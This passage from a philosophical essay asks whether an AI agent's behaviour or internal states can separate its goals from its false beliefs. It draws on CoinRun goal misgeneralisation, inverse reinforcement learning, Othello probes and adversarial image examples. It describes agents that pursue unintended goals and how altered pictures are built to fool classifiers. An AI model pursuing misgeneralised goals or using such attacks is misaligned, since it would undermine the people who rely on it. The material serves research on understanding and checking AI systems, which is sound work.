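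One of their tests, which let the agent run through the end wall, helps a little. An agent that expected to find the coin beside the wall should have stopped there, but this one ran through all 114 times it reached the wall. It might still have expected the coin to be further right, but this supposed belief did not change even when the coin was in plain view. If nothing the agent sees can change the belief, then "it wants the coin and believes that the coin is always further right" adds very little to "it wants to go right".

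A failure to recognise the coin is harder to rule out. The agent trained with some moved coins shows that a network of this kind can learn to detect a coin away from the wall, but it does not show that the original agent could. Langosco and colleagues also found that the original agent collected visible coins more often than an agent that ignored them would have by accident, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its route. The network's estimates of future reward were about the same with and without a coin on the screen, but that would be true whether the agent failed to see the coin or didn't care about it.

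Two of their other experiments involve the same ambiguity. In one, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its goal may have been to reach yellow things, or to reach the yellow line, which it mistook the gem for.

In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The game displayed collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. If it wanted keys, it seems to have had the wrong goal and also mistaken the displayed keys for more keys to collect, but if it wanted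 to reach anything on the screen that looked like a key, it made no perceptual mistake.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition cannot separate a mistaken perception from a different goal, because it includes goals but not beliefs. Under this definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward but is easier to predict as an agent with some goal than as a device. In a small gridworld, the method gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that headed for where the goal used to be, and about 7% to a policy that got stuck. An agent that wanted to reach the real goal but believed it was still in the old place would have made the same moves as the first policy and received the same score.

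### How later work describes the failure

*Institutional AI* (2026) states as settled that the CoinRun agents learned a preference for a direction rather than for coins. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more cautious. It studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. It accepts Langosco and colleagues' distinction between goals and capabilities as sensible for describing behaviour, but points out that an agent must understand what it can reach in order to reject a bad target. Such an agent could therefore head for the wrong place because of a false belief about its surroundings, and an observer would probably attribute the error to a wrong goal.

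*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) says only that such agents behave "as if" they were pursuing the wrong goal, and looks for training methods that prevent it. Suppose that only one training level in 1,000 has a moved coin, and that an agent which always runs right misses it there. If the coin is worth 1, missing it lowers the agent's average reward by only 0.001, so training that maximises the average may never correct the behaviour. Training can instead minimise the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result on any level, which here is the full 1. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest shortfall. In its experiments, methods based on the largest shortfall were more robust, although they did not always find the ideal policy.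 Such training should help whether the original agent failed to see the coin or didn't want it, so we couldn't tell from its success which was true.

### Finding a goal by changing the environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that an observer can recover an agent's goal by watching it in several environments. They imagine an experimenter who can decide what each action leads to. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, and each experiment eliminates half of the candidates for its favourite state. The same procedure finds its least favourite. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the favourite and least favourite states, and adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent switches. With 100 states and an accuracy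 of 1%, this takes about 21 experiments: seven to find the favourite state, seven to find the least favourite, and seven for all the gambles, which can run side by side.

The result does not fix the zero point or the unit of reward, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It also never rules out that the agent has no preferences, because such an agent could do anything, including what this one did.

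Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. How often such an agent picks each action then shows how strongly it prefers it. For a single environment, they prove that the possible rewards are exactly

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where f(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks it, λ measures how random its choices are, and γ discounts later rewards. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the sum is over all such situations. The function v gives the total reward the agent can expect from each situation, and the observer may choose it freely. With 100 situations and five actions there are 500 unknown rewards. The agent's behaviour supplies only 400 independent facts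 about them, which leaves 100 values of v to choose. Watching the same agent in a sufficiently different environment removes this freedom, apart from a constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve an ambiguity that remains in any single one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that more environments need not help is compatible with these results, which depend on stronger assumptions. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume a known amount of randomness around the best choice. Both can find a goal because they also assume that the agent is right about what its actions lead to, which rules out perceptual error. If we applied either method to a robot that wants blue things gone but, because of the lens, mistakes yellow things for blue, the robot would choose to destroy yellow things in every experiment,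 and we would wrongly conclude that it wants yellow things gone.

### When we know the goal but not the beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start by assuming that we know an agent's goal and that the agent takes whichever action is best according to its model of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the results of the agent's actions in the environment where we have watched it.

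In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and wants patients to recover. It knows that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Hospitals now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues write down two models of the disease that agree on everything so far observed but disagree about these patients:

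| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Patients so far, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose B for the new patients and a system with the second will choose A, but their past behaviour does not distinguish them. The past data show only that the system's estimate of B's advantage over A for the new patients is between −40 and +80 percentage points.

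This range widens if we are also unsure of the goal. Suppose the system has its own criterion for recovery, which is met in at least 90% of the cases where the observed measure shows recovery. The range is then −64 to +82. If we assume no connection between the observed measure and the system's goal, the range is −100 to +100, and we can infer nothing about what the system will do from its past behaviour. Observing the system in more environments narrows the range only if we assume something about its goal.

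### Tests that could break the tie

An experimenter can still learn a lot by giving a machine new ways to act on its goal or correct its mistakes. For the blue-firing robot with the lens on, the three goals in the first table predict different results, provided that the robot understands each test:

| Test | Wants blue things gone | Wants yellow things gone | Wants to fire at whatever registers as blue |
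|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lens off | Fires at blue things | Fires at yellow things | Fires at blue things |
| Add a second sensor that reads colours correctly | Switches to blue things | Keeps firing at yellow things | Keeps firing at yellow things |
| Give it an arm that can remove the lens | Removes it | Has no need to remove it | Has no need to remove it |
| Tell it the true colour after each shot | Switches to blue things | Keeps firing at yellow things | Keeps firing at yellow things |

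Taking the lens off and adding a second sensor would together separate all three goals, though no single test would. We already know that the robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* fires at blue things without the lens, and that its program has no use for a second sensor, an arm or information about colours. These results fit both a robot that wants to fire at whatever registers as blue and a robot that wants nothing, and no behavioural test can separate those two.

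The tests reveal more about a machine that can respond to them, but its responses depend on what it believes. A robot that wants to get rid of blue things might leave the lens on because it doesn't know that the lens inverts colours, or because it trusts its camera more than the new sensor. The experimenter can check these possibilities with further tests, such as showing the robot an object whose colour it already knows. Someone defending one description can always explain a result that doesn't fit by adding another false belief. But if the robot takes off the lens, consults the new sensor and changes its target when someone corrects it, the claim that it mistook yellow for blue explains its behaviour without any added false beliefs, while rival descriptions need several.

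Feedback on results can also change a goal as well as reveal one. If the reward-trained robot stops firing at yellow things after a hundred shots without a reward, it may have discovered its mistake, or training may have given it a new goal. Answering an agent's questions raises the same problem. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* describes a hypothetical surgical robot that notices its reward fits several goals, such as destroying blue cells or destroying cancer cells, and asks its programmers which one they meant. Its question would show that it can tell the goals apart. But the programmers' answer might give it a new goal, so its later behaviour would not show what its goal was before it asked.

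We could also ask the machine what it thought it was shooting at. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) recommends this kind of questioning, after finding that simulated agents' motivations could be inferred from their actions almost perfectly but their "belief systems" were identified less than half the time. Those belief systems are closer to moral outlooks than to beliefs about where things are, so the result doesn't show that perceptual beliefs are harder to infer than goals. The machine's answer would also be behaviour that we have to interpret, and it may be no more reliable as evidence than the shooting.

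An agent's limited perception can keep its behaviour from revealing its goal. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trained a neural network to predict simulated agents from their behaviour, and the network learned that agents can act on false beliefs. The agents differed in which objects they preferred and how far they could see. The network easily distinguished blind agents from those that could see a 3 × 3 area, but agents that saw 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 areas behaved almost alike. Blind agents' behaviour did not reveal which objects they preferred, so the network relied on its expectations about agents in general. It could separate goals from perception in many other cases, probably because it had trained on agents with a limited range of goals and senses. An observer of a single unfamiliar machine doesn't have that advantage.

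### Is the lens part of the robot?

All the tests above treat the lens as separate from the robot. If it is, fitting the lens changed the robot's surroundings. Light from a yellow object is now blue when it reaches the robot, which responds to blue light as it always did. If the lens is part of the robot, the surroundings are the same as before, and the robot has changed so that it now fires at the yellow light reaching it.

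Whether the robot has made an error can depend on whether the lens counts as part of it. Suppose its blue reading means "blue light is reaching me". If the lens is outside the robot, the reading is true, because blue light comes out of the lens. If the lens is part of the robot, the reading is false, because the light reaching the lens is yellow. If the reading instead means "blue object over there" or "blue at the camera's sensor", its truth does not depend on whether the lens is part of the robot.

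The boundary between robot and environment also affects what counts as evidence. Amin and Singh's method combines observations of one agent in several environments. If the lens is outside the robot, the robot's shots with and without it are observations of the same agent, and both sets show it firing when blue light reaches it. If the lens is part of the robot, we have watched two different agents, each in one environment. We would need a reason to think they share a goal before using one agent's shots to interpret the other's.

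People can raise similar questions about themselves. If tinted sunglasses make a white shirt look brown, we say the glasses are misleading, but if a surgeon replaces the lens in someone's eye with a tinted one, we are more likely to say something is wrong with the person's eyesight.

An observer can describe any agent as free of perceptual error by drawing the boundary between the agent and its surroundings tightly enough. If the camera counts as part of the surroundings, the robot is only a program that receives numbers, and it is never wrong about the numbers it receives. If the agent instead includes the Department of Homeland Security, this larger system has the goal of stopping terrorists, and its shot at a yellow object is a mistake.

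The robot's behaviour could give us some reason to count the lens as part of the robot or as part of its surroundings. A machine that checks its lens against a second sensor, cleans it and takes it off when it distorts is treating the lens as an object in its surroundings. Alexander's robot does none of this for its lens, but it does none of it for its camera either, so its behaviour gives us no reason to count the camera as part of the robot and the lens as part of its surroundings. For a robot that learned by reward, its history suggests an answer. The lens belongs to the system that training shaped if it was on throughout training, but not if someone added it afterwards. An observer who has only the record of shots cannot tell which of these happened.

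## What behaviour shows about internal states, and what looking inside adds

So far the observer has had only a record of the robot's shots. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that even knowing everything a machine would do in every possible circumstance would not settle whether it thinks, because a machine could behave just as a thinking person would while only looking up its replies.

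### Block's stored conversations

Block's machine holds a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in that time. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list them all and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
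2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine gives a sensible reply to anything the judge types. Block says it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

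A table could control a robot in the same way. Suppose a robot's camera reports one of three colours at each glance. There are 88,572 possible sequences of between one and ten glances, and a table could list an action for each. A real camera has far more possible readings, but Block argues that their number in a limited time is still finite. So a table could in principle reproduce the behaviour of a robot that takes off its colour-inverting lens, consults a second sensor and changes its target when someone corrects it. Such behaviour would normally be good evidence that the robot had mistaken yellow for blue, but nothing in the table seems to take anything for blue.

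If Block is right, the same behaviour can occur with or without thought or perception, so behaviour does not make claims about what a machine thinks or perceives true. It can still be evidence for them. Cappelen and Dever, for instance, treat what ChatGPT does as evidence that it has beliefs, and the mere possibility of Block's machine does not refute them.

Block thinks a machine can be intelligent without working like a person. If we met Martians who behaved like us but whose psychology worked on different principles, he would call them intelligent. He denies intelligence only to systems that produce their behaviour in certain ways, such as by looking up stored replies.

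### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The obvious objection is that the list of conversations would be impossibly long. Block assumes roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a machine of this kind could keep up a conversation. He estimates that conversation carries about 16.7 bits per second (200 words a minute at five bits per word), so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Even with an absurdly dense memory, storing roughly one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, a machine that filled the universe would last for only 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times wider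 would add 0.6 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds because the machine cannot fetch its replies faster than light. With a memory a mile in radius and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, it would run out in under six seconds.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, whether or not anyone could build it. He adds that the tapes might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible, though Shieber's calculation assumes a limit on how densely anything can store information.

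I think Block and Shieber are both right, but about different claims. Block's machine counts against the view that behaviour grounds intelligence. Shieber's limit supports treating behaviour as evidence, because it means that nothing that converses sensibly for an hour can be relying on a complete table of replies. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who say that Turing needed no more than this, since he claimed that a machine that did well in his test would think in the actual world, not in every possible one.

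Shieber's limit does not rule out a smaller table combined with a set of tricks. Block suggests that such a hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. One could also redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a memory that grows explosively. Block answers that anyone who does this concedes his point, because the new definition sets a condition on how the machine works inside.

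McDermott disagrees with Block about the table. If scientists had a program that worked as a human mind does, automatic rules for speeding up programs could in principle turn it into a table of all its replies, without anyone having to compose them. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the program.

The blue-firing robot raises a difficulty for McDermott's view. A robot that wants blue things gone and one that wants yellow things gone could fire at the same objects in every circumstance while making different mistakes. If we turned both programs into tables, the tables would be identical. For each table to inherit its robot's mistake, McDermott would have to accept that a table's beliefs depend on which program it came from, much as function-based theories make beliefs depend on history.

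### Recovering a model from behaviour

Block's argument leaves open how much an observer can learn from the behaviour of machines that people can build. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals well enough, an observer can work out a model of its environment from its choices alone.

The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for models that predict the effects of actions, for video generators and for learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates, each with a limited error, of the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Their proof makes these assumptions:

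- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. It is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent always sees which state the environment is in, and it does not choose at random.
- An observer can give the agent goals, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, or completing any one of several such sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
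- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the observer's estimate of it, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose each shot at a uniform has an 80% chance of destroying it, and the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1) on goals up to depth 101. The observer can then estimate the 80% to within six percentage points. At depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.6 points. Even if the agent is only a tenth as successful as the best possible agent, the error at that depth is at most two points.

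The idea of the proof is to make the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose it has to fire at ten uniforms in turn. It can achieve its goal by first turning left and then destroying at most *r* uniforms, or by first turning right and then destroying more than *r*. The observer tries different values of *r* and notes which way the agent turns:

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* hits | Chance of more than *r* hits | Best first move |
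|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Right |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Right |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Left |

If the agent always makes the best move and switches from right to left at *r* = 8, an observer who sees only the turns can infer that the probability that a shot succeeds is between about 74% and 84%. More shots narrow this range, and the observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state. If the agent sometimes turns the wrong way, the switching point is harder to locate, which is why δ appears in the bound.

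Richens and colleagues also tested this on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the last assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent could achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. It also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough.

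The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem does not apply to Alexander's blue-firing robot, because the robot does not accept goals at all.

### Whose model is it?

Behaviourists should welcome this result, because the observer does not need access to the agent's mechanism or have to assume that its preferences are rational. Internalists can welcome it too, because an agent's internal activity produces its choices. If those choices reveal what its environment is like, that information must be somewhere inside the agent.

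The theorem doesn't contradict Block, because it holds however the agent works. A gigantic table of actions that met the conditions would also "contain" a world model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode the model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows what is in it. They also say that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must model it, shows only that the controller does not act at random. That is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every state.

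The theorem also doesn't identify an agent's false beliefs. Suppose that when *r* is 8 the agent turns right, trying for more than eight hits. Its chance of success is 38% when it could have been 62%, a shortfall that a δ of 0.4 would allow. The observer will then overestimate how often shots succeed. The agent may overestimate this too, or it may have the right figure and plan badly. The bound limits the size of the observer's error but doesn't show which of these caused it.

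The original theorem leaves even less room for perceptual error, since it assumes the agent always sees which state it is in. Cifuentes drops that assumption, but his method still estimates the real environment, not the agent's picture of it.

Richens and colleagues describe a variation that assumes the agent does well according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes, and an observer who knows the real environment can see where the two differ. But this also assumes that the agent has a model, acts consistently with it, and is pursuing the goal it was given. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from behaviour and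 a goal. Chisholm's circle remains, because neither the goal nor the model can be worked out from behaviour alone.

A model of this kind also covers only the results of actions, while a perceptual error is about what is there now. An agent could know exactly what its laser does to blue uniforms and still mistake a yellow coat for a blue uniform. Researchers have tried to find out what an agent takes an object to be by examining the agent's internal states.

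### Agents that remember a falling block

In an early study of this kind, *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) evolved simulated agents with very small networks. Each agent is on the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid and can move one square sideways per step. Blocks two or four squares wide fall diagonally towards it, one at a time, for 20 steps, and it has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. Its four sensors point upwards, with a gap of two squares in the middle. Only three of the eight patterns they can register identify the block's size, so an agent that reacted only to its present view would often have to guess.

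Marstaller and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent represents, as distinct from what it is sensing at the moment. Their measure is

R = I(E : M | S)

where E is the state of the environment, M is the agent's internal state and S is the state of its sensors. R is the amount of information that the internal state carries about the environment beyond what the sensors carry at that moment. Suppose the present sensor pattern fits small and large blocks equally well. An internal unit that always recorded the block's size correctly would carry one bit about it, and a unit that was right 90% of the time would carry 0.53 bits. A digital camera scores zero, because what it stores depends entirely on what reaches its sensor. The blue reading in Alexander's robot also scores zero, since the program computes it from the current image.

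Marstaller and colleagues found that R increased as the agents evolved and correlated with how well they did the task. Each agent also built up its representations during its lifetime. They measured R separately for whether any sensor was on, which side the block was on, how big it was and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that choosing these four facts reflects their own view of what matters in the task.

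They argue that internal states like these can misrepresent, unlike the information in the sensors. If a unit still records "small" while a large block is falling, the agent may move to catch it. We can't tell from R when this happens, because R is an average over many cases. We also can't tell from R which state of the unit means "small". A unit that was wrong 90% of the time would carry the same 0.53 bits, and we could equally say that it was right 90% of the time in a reversed code. To decide which state means "small", we have to look at how the agent uses the unit, such as whether a given state leads it to move under the block or away from it.

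Baker and colleagues distinguish between what information a state carries and whether the system uses it. A rat looking for food in a maze might have brain activity that carries detailed information about the texture of the walls. That information makes no difference to finding the food, but it could matter if the rat decided to climb out.

### Editing the board inside an Othello network

Researchers can test whether a system uses a piece of information by changing that information. The best-known example, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave the network neither the rules nor a description of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

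Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the network's internal activity. The probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares, but that is still about one square per board on average. If the errors were independent, the probes would get the whole board right about a third of the time.

This doesn't yet show that the network represents the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training, recover the list of moves from the network's activity, and compute the board from those moves, in which case the probe would represent the board but the network would not.

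To rule this out, the researchers edited the network's activity so that a square counted as a different colour. In Othello a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, so changing the colour of one piece makes some moves legal and others illegal. After an edit, the network predicted moves that suited the edited board, although the list of moves it had received still described the original one.

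### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents some property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

In the Othello network, an accurate probe is evidence that a pattern carries information about a square. If erasing that information makes the network's predictions worse, the network was using it. To test whether the pattern can misrepresent the square, an experimenter edits it to encode the wrong colour and checks whether the network makes the predictions that would be right for that colour. Worse predictions alone aren't enough, because the edit may have damaged the network. This is a practical way to tell misperception from malfunction, since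 a network that misrepresents the board should still make sensible predictions for the board it represents.

Richens and colleagues think that tests like this risk circular reasoning, because requiring a network to adapt its behaviour consistently when someone edits its supposed model almost assumes that it has such a model. This objection seems too strong to me. The test can fail, since editing a square may leave the predictions unchanged or turn them into nonsense.

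A more serious limitation is that the experimenter caused the error. The edit shows that a state can be false about the board, but not that any of the network's ordinary mistakes arise this way. To test that, we have to check what board the probe finds when the unedited network predicts an illegal move. If the move would be legal on that board, the network probably had a false picture of the game. If the probe finds the correct board, something probably went wrong later. Arghal and colleagues made a similar comparison between their language model's wrong moves and the probe's map.

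### Did the edit change a belief or a goal?

In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They found parts of the network whose activity depended on where the cheese was. Changing that activity made the mouse head for a different part of the maze, although the cheese had not moved.

We could describe the edit as giving the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was, or as giving it a new goal of reaching the other place. The activity depended on the cheese's position, which favours the first description, but it also determined where the mouse went, as a goal would. A network that also used this information for something else, such as reporting where the cheese was, could help us choose. If it reported the edited position, the edit would seem to have changed its belief. If it reported the real position but still went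 to the edited one, the edit would seem to have changed its goal. The maze network only chooses moves, so there may be no fact about which description is right.

Some of an agent's internal states, such as plans, seem to be neither beliefs nor goals. Richens and colleagues cite 2025 work by Thomas Bush and others as a sign that agents can learn to plan without a built-in planner. Bush and his colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They could read from its internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and change its route by editing that activity. If such an agent gets a box stuck in a corner, its plan may show that it meant to push the box there. We would still have to find out whether it had misjudged where the corner was or had planned badly.

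### When the probe and the world disagree

Researchers usually judge a probe by how well its output matches the world. But if a probe classifies a white square as black, it may have misread the network, or it may have correctly read a network that represented the square as black. The 1.7% error rate of the Othello probes could include both kinds of case.

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth explains why misrepresentation is a problem for anyone who uses correlation to work out what internal states mean. If a network's horse pattern sometimes occurs by mistake when it sees a cow, a researcher looking for a pattern that occurs when and only when horses are present will not find one. The researcher may find the real horse pattern but conclude that it stands for a mixture of things. In cases where the network is mistaken, a probe that matches the world more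 closely is a worse guide to what the network takes the world to be.

The network's behaviour can help to settle this. If the probe's reading of a square differs from the square's real state, we can check which better predicts the network's next move. For Arghal and colleagues' language model, the real grid predicted moves slightly better overall than the probe's single best map, so the probe had probably made some mistakes of its own. This method assumes that the network acts sensibly on whatever it takes the board to be, as Dennett's interpreter assumes of a whole agent.

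### Why belief probes fail on new sentences

The same problem affects attempts to read a language model's beliefs. Researchers give a model statements, label each one true or false, and train a probe to tell true from false using the model's internal activity. They hope the probe will find whatever marks a statement as true for the model. In 2023, Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes of this kind and found that they failed to generalise even in simple ways. For example, probes trained on statements without "not" did badly on statements containing it.

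The likely reason is that many other properties go along with truth in the training statements. One such property is whether the main words often appear together:

| Statement | True? | Do the place names often appear together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe that responded to the place names would be right about both statements without "not" and wrong about both statements with it, so testing it only on the statements without "not" could not reveal the problem. This resembles the disjunction problem about the cow at night, but the question here is what the probe has found in the model.

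Adding negated statements to the training data would rule out this property, but others would remain. For example, most true statements are also ones that a well-informed writer would make, and tracking what writers would say would help a model predict text. Researchers can rule out such alternatives one at a time by finding statements that are true but lack the alternative property, or false but have it.

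Even a probe that worked on every kind of sentence might not detect the model's beliefs. Its training labels mark which statements are true, and these differ from the statements the model takes to be true whenever the model is mistaken. A probe for misperception has to work in exactly those cases. Researchers could instead use the model's answers as labels, but then the probe might only learn to predict those answers.

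### Interpretation moves inward

Looking inside a machine can settle some questions that its behaviour cannot. An engineer could easily tell Block's table from a program that works out its replies, even if the two always gave the same answers. The engineer could also see whether a robot compares each object with a stored description of its target or just follows a fixed list of actions.

But what the engineer finds inside still needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits both an agent that picks the best action for its goal and an agent with the opposite goal that picks the worst. Suppose the engineer opens a robot and finds that it gives each action a number and picks the action with the lowest. The engineer can't tell from the arithmetic whether the numbers are costs, which would make the robot an ordinary agent that does the best it can, or rewards,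 which would make it an agent that always does the worst thing available.

The blue-firing robot is similar. With the lens on, a yellow object gives a camera reading of (0, 0, 255), and the laser fires. Two people could agree about every number in the program and still disagree about whether the robot has made a mistake. One could say it has, because (0, 0, 255) means "blue", while the other could say that (0, 0, 255) is now the robot's code for yellow and that the robot is programmed to fire at yellow things.

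Both descriptions would be harder to maintain if the robot did more with its readings. Suppose it also sorted laundry, and had built up a pile of blue shirts before anyone fitted the lens. With the lens on, a reading of (0, 0, 255) makes it fire at a yellow coat and put a yellow shirt on the blue pile. Someone who says that the reading now means "yellow" has to explain why the robot is putting yellow shirts with the blue ones. If the robot has mistaken yellow for blue, that one error explains both actions.

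## Image classifiers: errors by whose standard?

We can say that a robot put a yellow shirt on the wrong pile only if something determines which pile was right. Researchers who build image classifiers fix the right answers in advance. People label each picture with what it shows, and a network's answer is wrong whenever it differs from the label. This gives the observer-relative view a measure of error that anyone can calculate. If a network's answers match 95 labels out of 100, its accuracy is 95%.

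When a network's answer doesn't match the label, it is wrong by people's standard, but the network has not necessarily misperceived the picture. Some pictures that researchers make to fool classifiers show that a network can give a wrong answer by this standard without misperceiving the picture.

### Pictures altered to change the answer

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and someone with access to a classifier can work out which small changes to the numbers would most affect its answer. After such changes to a photograph of a dog, the classifier may answer "cat", although a person sees no difference. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker looks for the picture x′ that minimises

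L(x′, t), while keeping the distance between x′ and the original picture below ε

where t is the label the attacker wants, L measures how badly the classifier's answer fits t, and ε is a small number.

Alterations designed to fool one network often fool another with a different design and different training pictures. That would be surprising if each network had its own accidental weak spots. It therefore counts against the view, held by many researchers, that these failures were accidents due to quirks of the training pictures or to the enormous number of ways a picture can vary.

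### Training a network on the "wrong" labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested another explanation, that the alterations contain something a classifier has good reason to use. Their experiment went like this:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on a standard collection of photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, for example of a dog, and chose a target class, for example "cat".
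3. They altered the photograph slightly so that the classifier would answer "cat".
4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat". To a person, it is still a dog with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network on these photographs and labels alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a reduced version of the larger ImageNet. In one version, they chose the target class at random for each photograph. In the other, each class had another class as its fixed target, so that every dog, for instance, became a "cat".

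| What the new network learned from | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed swap | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking result. A network that had learned from the visible animals would call every ordinary dog a cat and be wrong nearly every time, so this network must have learned from the alterations. Whatever it learned to associate with "cat" must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

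Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust features. Suppose y = 1 for pictures of cats and y = −1 for pictures of dogs, and the number f(x) measures some pattern in picture x. The pattern is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every picture. For example, a faint pattern might give f = 1 in 80% of cat pictures and −1 in the rest, and the reverse for dogs. The average is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the pattern is useful. But if a small change to any picture can switch f between 1 and −1, the attacker can bring the average down to −1. The shape of the ears might be no more useful, but small changes don't affect it.

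Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favour ears over an equally reliable pattern that people can't see. This also explains why one alteration fools many networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the swapped labels, and those that learned most from them were also the ones that the original alterations fooled most often. They conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which differences between pictures are small.

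### A real pattern can still mislead

A classifier that calls an altered picture of a dog a cat may be working properly, and the pattern it responds to is really in the picture. Its answer can still be wrong. Similarly, if someone presses a carved paw into wet mud, the prints are real, but a tracker who concludes that a dog has passed is mistaken.

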